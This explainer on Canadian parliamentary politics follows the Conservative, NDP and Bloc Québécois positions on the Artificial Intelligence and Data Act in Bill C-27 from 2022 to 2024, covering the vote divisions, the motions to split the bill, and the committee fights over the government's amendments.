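# Conservative, NDP and Bloc Québécois positions on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

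## The bill and the ways Parliament could change it

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law that would have set the first federal rules on how companies design, develop and use AI systems. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, Bill C-27. The bill was still in a House of Commons committee when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, so it never became law.

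The Liberals had no majority in those years, so whether AIDA passed depended partly on three opposition parties: the Conservatives, the largest of the three, to the government's right; the New Democratic Party (NDP), to its left; and the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec and defends that province's powers. All three wanted Parliament to handle AI separately from privacy, but they disagreed on whether AIDA itself should go forward.

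### Three acts in one bill

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, would have created three laws. Part 1 was the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), which would have replaced the privacy rules in PIPEDA, the 2000 federal law on how businesses handle personal information. Part 2 would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and to impose penalties. The parties later fought over the tribunal too. Part 3 was AIDA.

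The privacy parts of C-27 took over the content of an earlier bill, C-11, with some amendments, according to the Library of Parliament's summary, *Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022). The government introduced C-11 on 17 November 2020, but it died when Parliament dissolved for an election in August 2021. Under C-27, people would gain a right to have a company delete their data, and the Privacy Commissioner could issue orders. On the Commissioner's recommendation, the tribunal could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever was higher.

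MPs already had plenty of material on privacy. The Commissioner had sent a parliamentary committee a submission on C-11 in May 2021, and that committee had been recommending changes to PIPEDA since 2018. There was also pressure from Europe. The European Union lets personal data flow to Canada without extra safeguards because it judged PIPEDA adequate in 2001, and by 2022 a fresh assessment was due.

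AIDA had no such history, since C-11 had contained nothing like it. François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister and the bill's sponsor, defended including it when he opened debate (House of Commons debates, 4 November 2022). He argued that protecting personal information was not enough, because Canadians also had to be able to trust the technologies built on it. That is a fair reason for wanting both laws, but a weaker one for combining them in one bill, since the privacy law had been through several years of argument and AIDA had been through none.

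### What AIDA would have done

AIDA placed its main duties on anyone who designed, developed or made available an AI system. They had to determine whether the system was "high-impact". If it was, they had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and monitor whether their measures worked. Anyone who offered or ran a high-impact system had to publish a plain-language description of it. If its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm, the person responsible had to notify the minister as soon as feasible.

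The bill did not define "high-impact system". Cabinet would set the criteria later by regulation, and regulations do not ordinarily go to a vote in the House. Cabinet would also decide what "material harm" meant. Barry Sookman (2023), in a legal critique of the bill, concluded that all the obligations on AI systems were left to future regulations. This slightly overstates the case, because AIDA itself listed what a public description of a system had to explain, such as its intended use and the kinds of decisions it makes. In practice he was close to right, because almost none of these duties could take effect until regulations established which systems were high-impact, and MPs had to vote on the bill before then.

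Then there were the minister's powers. Cabinet would make most of the regulations and the minister the rest, on matters such as record-keeping and the form of notices. The minister would also enforce them. According to Charland and colleagues, the minister could order a company

- to hand over its records,
- to undergo an audit at its own cost,
- to carry out measures in response to the audit,
- to stop using a high-impact system, given reasonable grounds to believe that it posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

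Once the minister filed such an order in the Federal Court, it would be enforceable like any order of that court.

AIDA provided for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, who would be less independent than the title suggests. The minister could designate a senior official to the post but did not have to, and would choose which powers to delegate. The law firm Blakes contrasted this with the Privacy Commissioner, who is an independent agent of Parliament. The AI commissioner would work inside the innovation ministry, which was also responsible for helping Canada's AI industry grow.

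AIDA applied only to the private sector. It left out federal government institutions and any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) or the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency. Cabinet could exempt other federal and provincial bodies by regulation. A bank's system for scoring loan applicants might therefore fall under the law, while a federal department's system for scoring benefit claims would not.

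Even within the private sector, AIDA covered only international and interprovincial trade, where the federal government has constitutional authority. The law firm Dentons noted that the government's companion document to AIDA did not explain how the act would work alongside provincially regulated activities or any AI law a province might pass. This mattered to the Bloc because Quebec is one of three provinces (with British Columbia and Alberta) whose privacy laws Ottawa accepts as "substantially similar" to PIPEDA, so the provincial law mostly applies there instead. The CPPA kept a procedure for recognizing provincial privacy laws in this way.

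The definition of harm was narrow too. It covered physical or psychological harm, property damage and economic loss, but only when an individual suffered them. "Biased output", defined using the prohibited grounds in the Canadian Human Rights Act, also meant adverse treatment "in relation to an individual". The definition of harm does not clearly cover a system that spreads false reports during an election if no particular voter can show a loss. *The Logic*'s "Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work" reported critics' demands that the law also address collective harms and workers' rights.

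The penalties, by contrast, were specific. A company that broke its duties under the act faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. AIDA also created general offences, which applied to all AI systems, not just high-impact ones. They covered using personal information that one knows or believes was obtained illegally, releasing a system with intent to defraud the public, and releasing a system that causes serious harm while knowing that such harm is likely or being reckless about it. For these offences, a company could be fined up to $25 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever was greater, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day. The act left only the lighter administrative penalties, which need no criminal trial, for cabinet to work out.

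### Who had the votes

The September 2021 election left the Liberals ten seats short of the 170 they needed for a majority in the 338-seat House. The parties held seats on the industry committee, which studied C-27, in roughly the same proportions as in the House, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2023).

| Party | House seats won, 2021 | Industry committee, January 2023 |
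|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 160 | 6, including the chair |
| Conservative | 119 | 4 |
| Bloc Québécois | 32 | 1 |
| NDP | 25 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 0 |

The Liberal government needed the support of one other party for a majority, and the Conservatives, the Bloc or the NDP could each provide it. The Liberals had 185 votes with the NDP and 192 with the Bloc. To defeat the government, the three opposition parties had to combine their 176 votes. If any one of them abstained, the Liberals had more votes than the other two combined. By-elections and departures later moved these figures by a few seats but did not change which pairs of parties made a majority.

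The Liberals' usual partner was the NDP. On 22 March 2022, three months before C-27 was introduced, Trudeau and the NDP leader, Jagmeet Singh, announced a confidence-and-supply agreement under which the NDP would support the government on budgets and confidence votes in return for action on priorities such as dental care. Singh ended it on 4 September 2024. The agreement covered most of the bill's life, but it did not oblige the NDP to support C-27, and the party could vote against an ordinary bill without bringing the government down. The Liberals could also get support from other parties. On the morning when debate on C-27 opened, the House passed an income tax motion by 207 votes to 109. The Bloc and the NDP voted with the government, and only the Conservatives voted against.

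In committee the margins were thinner. Joël Lightbound, the Liberal chair, could vote only to break a tie, which left five Liberals facing six opposition members. The Bloc's single member or the NDP's could give the government a 6–5 win, and all three parties together could beat it by the same score. The four Conservatives could not carry anything without help. (The Liberals later escaped this position. In April 2026, with a majority in the House, they added MPs to the standing committees so as to outvote the opposition on each one, according to The Wire Report's *Liberals use new power to stack heritage, industry committees with extra MPs* (2026).)

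With these numbers, a few individuals mattered a lot. Rick Perkins, the Conservative critic for innovation, was a vice-chair of the committee and led his party's work there. Ryan Williams, the party's critic for competition, also sat on the committee and gave the first Conservative speech on the bill in the House. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative from Calgary and a former minister, was not a regular member of the committee but became one of the party's main voices on AI.

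Brian Masse, from Windsor, Ontario, was the NDP's innovation critic and its only committee member, so the party's position on C-27 was largely his. Sébastien Lemire was the Bloc's innovation critic and the committee's other vice-chair. René Villemure gave the Bloc's opening speech in the House, and Jean-Denis Garon spoke for the party later in committee.

### The stages of a bill, and what "splitting" meant

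A government bill starts in the House of Commons with first reading, its formal introduction. At second reading, MPs debate the bill's general principle and vote on whether to send it to a committee. The committee hears witnesses and then goes through the text clause by clause, voting on amendments. The bill returns to the House for the report stage, where MPs can consider more amendments, and for a final vote at third reading. The Senate then repeats much the same process before the bill receives royal assent. A bill that has not received royal assent when the session ends dies, and the government has to start over or get the House to revive it.

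C-27 got no further than committee. Michael Walsh, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explained the committee's rules in September 2023, as its study was about to begin. Members could propose any amendment that helped the bill achieve its purpose, but they could not widen its scope or alter the principle that the House had approved at second reading. There was no time limit, so an opposition party without the votes to defeat a clause could still take up the committee's time with it.

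Many MPs said they wanted to "split" the bill, but they used the word for three different things, which would have had very different effects on AIDA.

One option was to divide the vote. In June 2017 the House adopted Standing Order 69.1, which is reprinted in the House of Commons' *Selected Decisions of Speaker Geoff Regan 2015–2019*. It lets the Speaker divide the question when a government bill repeals, amends or enacts more than one act and no common element connects its provisions. MPs then vote separately on different parts of the bill, so a party can vote for privacy reform and against AIDA. The Speaker can do this only at second and third reading, as Regan told an MP who in 2017 wanted to divide a vote at an earlier stage of a national security bill. The House of Commons' *The Legislative Process / Form of Bills* records the exchange. If both votes pass at second reading, the whole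 bill goes to one committee.

The House also holds a single debate on the whole bill, which could leave little time for AI. In an April 2023 speech, reproduced in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, Lightbound spent nearly all his time on privacy and then told the House that he had most wanted to talk about AI. The Speaker did allow a divided vote on C-27, and AIDA passed that vote.

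A committee cannot split a bill in two on its own authority, but the House can give it that power by passing an instruction motion. Splitting C-27 this way would have made AIDA a separate bill with its own timetable, and the privacy bill could have gone ahead without it. Such motions are "permissive rather than mandatory", in the words of the procedural manual quoted in the House of Commons' *Selected Decisions of Speaker Peter Milliken 2001–2011*, so the committee may decline to use the power. To split the bill against the government's wishes, the three parties would have had to win votes in both the House and the committee.

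Other MPs wanted the government to withdraw AIDA and start again with a new bill. This would have ended AIDA as written, whereas an instruction motion would have preserved its text. It was also the only option the opposition could not bring about by itself, since only the government could withdraw its own proposal and draft another. The closest substitute was to vote down clause 39 in committee. That clause contained all of AIDA, and six opposition votes could have removed it.

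## Second reading, November 2022 to April 2023

### Two votes on one bill

MPs had debated C-27 for only one day when the NDP asked for a separate vote on AIDA. On 22 November 2022 Peter Julian, the party's House leader, rose on a point of order and asked the Speaker to divide the vote under Standing Order 69.1 (openparliament.ca, 2022). Julian accepted that the CPPA and the tribunal belonged together, but he read out the purposes of the CPPA and AIDA to show that AIDA was different. The CPPA's purpose was to protect personal information, while AIDA's was to regulate trade in AI systems and to prohibit conduct that could seriously harm people. Julian agreed that Parliament should regulate AI, but he thought it should do so separately.

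He also anticipated the reply that all three acts concerned digital technology. In 2018 an earlier Speaker, Geoff Regan, had ruled that a bill's principle differs from its field. Two measures can belong to the same policy area and still be distinct enough for MPs to vote on them separately.

The Conservatives backed Julian the same day. In a speech available on openparliament.ca, their House leader, Andrew Scheer, pointed to how few cross-references AIDA made to the rest of the bill. In 2018 Regan had kept two parts of another bill together, one on impact assessments and one on energy regulation, because each referred repeatedly to bodies and procedures in the other. AIDA did not mention the tribunal, and it mentioned the CPPA only once, to use its definition of personal information.

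A parliamentary secretary replied for the government on 23 November, arguing that privacy linked all three parts (openparliament.ca). The secretary said that Canadians consulted on C-11 had worried about what AI systems would do with their information, and that privacy law could only partly address this. MPs who considered the first two parts without AIDA would have an incomplete picture, the secretary argued. This is a reasonable case for debating the acts together, but Julian had not asked for separate debates. And if privacy law could not deal with everything AI does, AIDA was partly about something other than privacy, as Julian had argued.

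On 28 November, the Speaker, Anthony Rota, agreed with the government that the use and protection of personal information was a broad theme of the bill. But because there was only one cross-reference between AIDA and the rest of the bill, he did not think the theme was enough to justify a single vote. He ruled that MPs would vote once on Parts 1 and 2 and separately on Part 3. If they defeated either, he would have the bill reprinted before the committee took it up, according to the ruling on openparliament.ca.

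A majority of MPs could now remove AIDA and keep the privacy reform. The committee would still study the bill as a whole, but not everyone understood this. In March 2023, Alexandre Boulerice of the NDP told the House he was pleased that MPs would study the bill in two parts.

### Conservatives: split, rewrite or shelve

The Conservatives agreed that AIDA was in the wrong bill but disagreed about what should happen to it. Ryan Williams, who gave the party's first speech on 4 November, spent most of it on privacy, which he wanted the bill to recognize as a fundamental right, and turned to AI near the end. According to the House of Commons' *Commons Debates* (2022), he wanted the AI part completely rewritten and put in its own bill. He complained that the government had begun consulting on it only in June, the month it introduced the bill, and that AIDA provided for no independent expert regulator.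 AIDA also left out facial recognition, which the ethics committee had just studied. Williams said the committee had learned that the technology misidentified Black women 38% of the time. A few minutes later, answering a fellow Conservative, he suggested consulting widely on the AI part and "perhaps" scrapping it until it was ready.

Rick Perkins was harsher in the House of Commons on 28 November, before the Speaker ruled. He called AIDA a "rushed bolt-on" and wanted it out of the bill. He objected mainly to the minister's powers. The minister, he said, could make the law, investigate violations, determine guilt and impose penalties without going to Parliament, cabinet or any third party.

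That was partly wrong. Cabinet would have made most of the regulations, and a court would have had to convict a company or person before imposing the heaviest fines or a prison sentence. Perkins had a stronger case when he objected to penalties for breaking rules that nobody had written yet. He also predicted that AIDA would drive AI work to countries with clearer laws, but gave no evidence. Marty Morantz, a Conservative from Winnipeg, later made the same prediction and noted that Canadian AI firms had raised $658 million in venture capital in 2019. That figure indicates how much Canada had to lose, but it isn't evidence that AIDA would have driven investment away.

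Perkins was less definite about the bill as a whole. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc accused the Conservatives of wanting to keep it from reaching a committee. Perkins answered that MPs should defeat the bill if they did not get a separate vote on AI. He also had serious objections to the privacy parts, but he discussed amendments a committee might make to them. As late as 7 March 2023, Kevin Lamoureux, a Liberal parliamentary secretary, told the House he understood that the Conservatives supported the bill.

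On 20 April, four days before the vote, Michelle Rempel Garner argued that ChatGPT had made AIDA's approach obsolete. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November, just after the Speaker's ruling. She compared reading the bill to reading one meant to regulate "scribes and calligraphers" four months after the printing press arrived. Her speech is in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #181 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*.

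She gave several reasons for shelving AIDA:

- It moved rule-making out of Parliament and into the hands of a few regulators, working behind closed doors.
- It concentrated on punishment and had little to offer on how Canada would do well in an economy built on AI.
- The final regulations were years away, and the process for making them was too rigid for a technology that was changing so quickly.

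Her alternative began with MPs and senators learning about the technology before the parties settled into fixed positions. She and Senator Colin Deacon were setting up an all-party working group for this purpose. Parliament would then agree on principles and direct the government to follow them. One principle she suggested was that Canada should work with other countries to avoid a patchwork of national rules, perhaps through an international agency like the one for civil aviation, an idea she took from the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel. Another was that governments should encourage research but could pause the release of new systems while they set up safety checks, much as regulators require clinical trials before a drug goes on sale. She also wanted work on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and on how to govern if AI one day surpasses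 human abilities.

This was a much broader view of AI than anything in the November speeches, and her point about speed was a good one. It is less clear that ChatGPT had put AIDA out of date. The bill's definition of AI covered systems built on neural networks, such as ChatGPT, and cabinet could have classed chatbots as high-impact by regulation. She also wanted Parliament to keep control of the rules, which was in tension with her call for rules that could change quickly and did not depend on rigid definitions. Regulators can usually change rules faster than Parliament can pass an act, which is the normal argument for leaving details to regulation.

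Rempel Garner first asked the government to take AIDA out of Bill C-27, then said the whole bill should stay out of committee because its privacy parts also needed so many amendments. Morantz, who spoke next, wanted MPs to vote the bill down.

The Conservatives' demands ranged from moving AIDA to a separate bill, to rewriting it, to having no AI law until Parliament and the government had rethought the matter. They could vote against AIDA for any of these reasons, so it would be impossible to tell from the vote alone which option they preferred.

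### The NDP: fix it in committee

Brian Masse challenged Morantz, saying that if MPs stopped the bill now, they would have to trust the government to consult more people and bring back something better, and would lose the chance to hear from hundreds of witnesses in public. He asked how long it would then take to deal with AI. Morantz gave no timetable, replying that the bill was too flawed for a committee to repair.

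Committee rules partly supported Morantz, because members could not widen a bill's scope after second reading. But Masse was right that defeating the bill would return the whole question to the government, which had written the text the Conservatives disliked.

Masse set out the NDP's position on 28 November. He thanked the minister for bringing AI before Parliament, but said the subject was new to the House and "should be entirely separate". The NDP's compromise was a separate vote. He called the bill "a bit lopsided towards the business sector" and pointed to years of lobbying by Google and other large technology companies. This criticism was mainly of the CPPA, which would let companies use personal information without consent in many situations and often let them decide for themselves whether an exception applied.

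The NDP also had a reason to keep the privacy parts moving. Masse said the credit-rating company Equifax had agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle lawsuits in the United States after a data breach. Boulerice told the House of Commons on 7 March 2023 that Canada's Privacy Commissioner had obtained a compliance agreement that included no fines or damages. He also accused the Liberals of habitually putting commercial interests ahead of citizens' rights.

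Matthew Green, an NDP MP from Hamilton, said more about AIDA that day. He too would vote to send C-27 to committee, but he called it inadequate and too big to deal properly with both AI and consumer protection. He wanted

- an AI commissioner who answered to Parliament and not to the minister,
- an independent tribunal to impose penalties,
- a law that also covered government institutions,
- a definition of AI based on what systems are used for, so that it would not go out of date when the techniques changed.

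Most of these changes would have made AIDA stricter or broader. Perkins also wanted less power for the minister, but he feared that AIDA would drive companies away, whereas Green feared that it would let companies and governments off too lightly. They could agree on separating AI from privacy without agreeing on what an AI law should do. (Green's demand to cover government might also have run into the committee's rule on scope, since AIDA expressly left federal institutions out.)

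The NDP also listened to industry. Boulerice represented a part of Montreal with a cluster of AI companies, and people there had told him they feared Ottawa was moving too fast. They wanted Canada's rules to be compatible with American and European ones, to make it easier to attract talent.

### The Bloc and Quebec's privacy law

The Bloc began by asking the government to split the bill. On 4 November René Villemure called AIDA "more of a draft than a law". He argued that the government had worked out how to enforce AIDA but not what it should require, and that apart from a few generalities it relied on the good faith of industry. He wanted the government to listen to the criticism and come back with a better version, as it had done with C-11. The privacy parts could go ahead in the meantime. He still promised the Bloc's support at second reading.

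Sébastien Lemire was more patient with AIDA. In his speech of 28 November on openparliament.ca, he complained mainly that nobody could judge its scope until the government explained what a high-impact system was. He thought that about 90% of products with some AI built in should pose no problem, but that if the regulations treated everything as high-risk, only companies the size of Google might be able to risk using AI. He also thought it was important to "start somewhere" and that experts could help the committee improve the text. ChatGPT did not change the Bloc's position. Caroline Desbiens, a Bloc MP and songwriter, worried that it could take her 80 songs and produce an 81st in the same style. She concluded, in a speech on openparliament.ca, that the committee should take its time.

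Lemire's other condition was that Law 25, Quebec's 2021 privacy reform, take precedence. He had told Champagne so in January 2022, before the government introduced the bill, and he now thanked the minister for listening. According to Villemure, Law 25 requires free, informed and express consent before anyone uses or shares personal information, and it protects Quebecers' data wherever a company uses it. Under C-11, a Quebec company would also have come under federal law whenever data left the province, and the two laws did not match.

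The government's answer was clause 122(2) of the CPPA. It allowed cabinet to exempt an organization or activity, or a whole class of them, from the CPPA if it was satisfied that a "substantially similar" provincial law applied. The exemption covered only the collection, use or disclosure of information "within that province". (The government kept an exemption of this kind in its 2026 privacy bill, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.)

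This gave Quebec less than Lemire's thanks suggested. The exemption required a cabinet order, which the clause did not oblige cabinet to issue. Lamoureux said only that Quebec's law was likely to qualify, and Desbiens pointed out that the bill itself offered no guarantee. The government's accounts of the clause also conflicted. Villemure told the House of Commons that the minister's office had assured him a Quebec business would be fully exempt, even if its data left the province. But Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal parliamentary secretary, said that PIPEDA still applied to data crossing provincial borders and to federally regulated businesses, and that the CPPA copied this approach. The wording of the clause fits her account better than his.

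AIDA appears to have had no equivalent to the CPPA clause, which was the only one the Bloc's speakers cited when they discussed the protection of Quebec's law. Cabinet could exempt provincial government bodies from AIDA, but that would not have helped a private company. One of AIDA's stated purposes was to set common requirements "applicable across Canada", which left little room for a province to substitute its own.

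A provincially regulated lender in Quebec might use AI to score loan applicants, collecting their income and payment history in the province. If cabinet has issued an exemption order, Law 25 governs that information instead of the CPPA. If the lender then sends the file to a company in Toronto that calculates the score, the CPPA applies to that transfer, according to Saks, though the minister's office had told Villemure that it would not. A bank would be under the CPPA throughout, because Ottawa regulates banks.

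AIDA would apply to the scoring system if the regulations made credit scoring high-impact and the Toronto company supplied the system across a provincial border. The companies responsible would have to check the system for biased output, reduce the risks and publish a description of it. An order under clause 122(2) would not remove these duties, because it gave an exemption only from the CPPA. Lemire had therefore obtained a possible exemption for the applicant's data, but apparently none for the scoring system. Law 25 has its own rules on automated decisions, and the Bloc took up the overlap in committee.

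### The votes of 24 April 2023

Both votes passed. The House adopted Parts 1 and 2 by 205 to 109 and AIDA by 203 to 112. The House of Commons' *Journals* (2023) list the members by name without their parties. Matching each name to a party gives this result:

| | Parts 1 and 2: for–against | AIDA: for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 148–0 | 147–0 |
| Conservative | 0–109 | 0–111 |
| Bloc Québécois | 28–0 | 28–0 |
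| NDP | 24–0 | 24–0 |
| Green | 2–0 | 2–0 |
| Independent | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| Total | 205–109 | 203–112 |

The small difference between the totals reveals almost nothing about AIDA. Only one MP, the independent Kevin Vuong, voted for the privacy parts and against AIDA. The rest of the difference came from members who voted only once. Two Liberals voted only in the first vote, and one Liberal and two Conservatives voted only in the second.

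The NDP and the Conservatives had both asked for a way to treat the two halves of the bill differently, but each party voted the same way on both. The NDP voted to send both halves to committee, and the Conservatives voted against sending either, including the privacy reform. Perkins voted with his party, though he had given the lack of a separate vote as a reason to defeat the bill. The Conservatives had real objections to the CPPA, which may be enough to explain their votes.

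The Bloc and NDP votes mattered more for AIDA. If both parties had opposed it, it would have lost by 164 to 151, and the privacy bill could have gone to committee without it. If only one had, AIDA would still have passed. The vote was the opposition's simplest chance to separate AI from privacy, since it needed neither an instruction motion nor the government's consent. But defeating AIDA would also have ended it as written, and neither party wanted that yet. Desbiens had explained that the Bloc could support the AI part at second reading and still vote against it at third. C-27 went to the industry committee with AIDA in it.

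## Committee hearings, June 2023 to April 2024

### The June motion to split the bill in three

Seven weeks after the second-reading votes, the Conservatives tried to split C-27 into three bills: one for the CPPA, one for the tribunal and one for AIDA. On 15 June 2023 Ryan Williams, seconded by Rick Perkins, moved an instruction that would have let the industry committee do this (House of Commons, *Journals No. 214*, 2023). The committee had not yet begun its study.

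Perkins argued that the three acts had little to do with each other and that MPs deserved to vote on each one. In openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #214 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, he objected that under AIDA the minister would define AI, set the rules on whether someone had broken the law, and then fine the offender. He called this "a total usurping of Parliament". He was wrong about the definition, because AIDA contained one, and he overstated the minister's other powers, as he had at second reading.

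As an alternative, he pointed to the United States and Britain, which he said were letting departments that already knew an industry regulate its use of AI, as a transport department might do for cars. AIDA would give the job to one central office in the industry ministry, and moving it into its own bill would not have changed that. His colleagues raised other objections. Williams complained that AIDA ignored collective harms, such as threats to democracy, and left out government systems, which was close to what the NDP had been saying. Dan Albas, a Conservative from British Columbia, feared that the act would push AI companies to the United States.

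Liberal MP Kevin Lamoureux called the motion a filibuster. He said that the House had been about 20 minutes from passing a child-care bill, and that three bills would give the Conservatives more to obstruct. Perkins replied that the government had waited months to bring C-27 up for debate. Both complaints had some basis. MPs had already spent three hours that day on a Conservative motion about a justice committee report, and the government had let C-27 sit from June to November 2022.

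Yves Perron of the Bloc called the motion "a stunt to delay the agenda", though he also blamed the government for managing the calendar badly. He said he understood the case for dividing the bill but thought the committee should decide. The committee, however, first needed the House's permission, which the motion would have given.

The House debated the motion for about 40 minutes, then broke off at 2 p.m. for members' statements without voting on it. C-27 was still one bill when the committee took it up in September.

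### Amendments without a text

François-Philippe Champagne opened the committee's study on 26 September 2023 by announcing eight amendments, three to the privacy part and five to AIDA. The AIDA amendments would define classes of high-impact systems, add duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and separate the duties of companies that develop AI from those of companies that use it. They would also strengthen the AI commissioner and bring AIDA closer to the European Union's AI Act and to the practice of other advanced economies. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 086* (2023) shows Brian Masse interrupting to ask for the legal text. Champagne answered that the government would table it at clause-by-clause study, which would come after the witnesses had testified.

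The other two parties also objected. The Bloc's Sébastien Lemire agreed with Masse that the work was much harder without the text of the amendments. Bernard Généreux, a Quebec Conservative, asked whether the minister had written them on a paper napkin, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The complaint was reasonable because dozens of witnesses were about to comment on provisions that the minister had just promised to change.

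Two days later Brad Vis, a Conservative, moved that the committee order Champagne to produce the amendments. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal, replied, according to openparliament.ca, that the minister had never claimed to have amendments, only to have proposed some. This is hard to reconcile with Champagne's earlier statement to Lemire that he already had a draft.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings, Meeting 87* (2023) record that the order, which gave the minister five business days, passed 6 to 5, with the three opposition parties voting against the Liberals. Perkins also wanted to pause the study until the text arrived. Masse voted with him, but Lemire sided with the Liberals, and the pause was rejected 6 to 5.

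Champagne replied in a letter of 3 October that described the amendments without giving their wording. The letter listed uses of AI that would count as high-impact, including health care, policing and employment decisions. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications* that the list also covered content moderation and search algorithms.

Perkins was not satisfied, and on 17 October he moved to summon the deputy minister and postpone all further meetings on the bill until the committee had the texts. In his speech, recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 089* (2023), he said that no lawyer could advise a client based on such general descriptions, and that the bill carried prison terms. He gave the example of an academic who could go to jail because a company later commercialized the academic's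 system. That was an exaggeration, since AIDA's prison offences required intent, knowledge or recklessness. But he was right that the bill did not clearly divide responsibility between the people who build a system and those who later sell or run it.

Masse called the affair "a train wreck for no reason" and said the government should have put privacy in a separate bill. Lemire thought the demand for the texts was legitimate but was unwilling to delay the witnesses to get them. Masse found the compromise. The committee dropped the postponement and the summons, and asked only for the wording of the privacy amendments, by 20 October. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Minutes of Proceedings, Meeting 89* (2023) show that every party voted for the compromise. The committee agreed to wait for the text of the AIDA amendments until the hearings turned to AI.

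### What the letter of 28 November changed

That text came with a letter of 28 November and a guide explaining it, both from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), Champagne's ministry. The amendments rewrote much of the act. A system would now be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into a class listed in a new schedule. There were seven classes:

- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
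- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and with what priority
- the use of biometric information to identify people without their consent, or to assess their behaviour or state of mind
- the moderation of content on online platforms, and decisions about which content to show first
- health care and emergency services, except for medical devices already under federal regulation
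- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about individuals
- police work

Cabinet could still add, change or remove classes by regulation. Before doing so, it would have to consider how severe and widespread the harm might be, who might suffer it, and whether other laws already dealt with it adequately.

Separate rules for general-purpose systems would require a company, before releasing one, to assess the harm that foreseeable uses might cause, test its safeguards, and have a qualified outsider check its compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would have to make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognize the output as AI-made, either unaided or with free software. Any AI system that someone might reasonably mistake for a human being would have to identify itself as AI, whether or not it was high-impact.

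The amendments also split the category of "person responsible" into separate roles, with different duties for suppliers of machine-learning models, suppliers of high-impact systems and operators of those systems. None of these duties would apply until someone put the model or system on the market or into use, which addressed much of Perkins's worry about researchers.

The opposition had asked for some of these changes since second reading:

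| Complaint | Pressed by | Government's answer | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew what "high-impact" meant | Bloc, Conservatives | Seven classes in a schedule | Cabinet could rewrite the list |
| The minister had too much power | Conservatives, NDP | The AI commissioner would investigate and audit | The commissioner stayed in the ministry, and the minister could still order remedies |
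| ChatGPT had overtaken the bill | Conservatives | Duties for general-purpose systems | Much of the detail would come in regulations |
| The act exempted government | NDP, some Conservatives | Duties on companies selling AI to police and courts | Government bodies remained exempt |
| The act ignored collective harm | Some Conservatives | Cabinet would weigh social harms when changing the list | The ministry proposed no new definition of harm |
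| Canada's rules might not match those abroad | NDP | Definitions and duties closer to those of the OECD and EU | Companies would still have to follow each jurisdiction's law |
| AI belonged in a separate bill | All three | None | One bill |

This substantial response addressed the complaint about "high-impact" better than any other. The change to the commissioner was weaker, and gave the office less independence from the minister than Matthew Green of the NDP had wanted. In its guide, the ministry acknowledged that others had raised concerns about a conflict of interest, and promised to keep the commissioner's office structurally separate.

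### The November motion to take AIDA out

On 30 November, two days after the letter, Williams tried again to divide the bill. His motion, seconded by Michelle Rempel Garner, would have let the committee split it into two bills instead of three, one for AIDA and one for the CPPA and the tribunal. In his speech, available on openparliament.ca, he said that AIDA was so weak that it "really needs to be scrapped", and that separating it could save the privacy reform.

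Rempel Garner, who spoke next, noted that OpenAI had released ChatGPT exactly a year earlier. She repeated her comparison of AIDA to rules for scribes and said that splitting the bill would give the government time to coordinate with its trading partners. Neither she nor Williams mentioned in their speeches that the government had just proposed rules for systems like ChatGPT. This was a serious omission because the amendments addressed part of their case. They could still have argued that such large changes, sent to the committee 17 months after the bill's introduction, were a reason to start over.

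Rempel Garner ended by moving to adjourn the debate. She later said, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #259 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, that this would have let the House vote on splitting the bill. The motion would more likely have prevented that vote. Earlier that day, the Liberals had used the same kind of motion to stop a debate on a bank merger, and the House moved on to other business without deciding the question.

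MPs rejected the adjournment by 203 to 112, with the Bloc and the NDP joining the Liberals, according to the House of Commons' *Journals No. 259* (2023). Lamoureux then moved that the House go on to the orders of the day, the government's own business. The motion passed by 171 to 145 and ended the debate, so MPs never voted on whether to separate AIDA.

The NDP decided that second vote. The Bloc sided with the Conservatives, but 21 New Democrats voted with the Liberals and one voted against them. Had those 21 voted the other way, Lamoureux's motion would have failed by 166 votes to 150 and the debate would have continued. Masse was among the 21, six weeks after he had said that the government should have separated the legislation. He may not have changed his mind, because the vote was about the day's agenda and the government wanted to introduce its bill on the fall economic statement. Still,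 the NDP could have prolonged debate on a split and instead voted to proceed to government business.

### What the parties drew from the witnesses

During the November debate, Williams claimed that every witness had basically called AIDA terrible and weak. He said he had asked seven of them to rate it from one to ten, and six had given it a one. Those ratings were a few weeks old, so they applied to the original text and not to the amendments of 28 November. The committee had also focused its early hearings on privacy and left AIDA for later. The scores suggest that few of the witnesses Williams asked liked AIDA as introduced, but they do not show whether those witnesses wanted Parliament to repair the act, move it or drop it.

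The Conservatives cited Barry Sookman, the lawyer who had criticized AIDA's reliance on regulations, more than any other witness. To support her call to start again, Rempel Garner quoted his view that AIDA would not adequately protect the public from high-impact systems, and that it concentrated power in a way that undermined Parliament and "sets a dangerous precedent".

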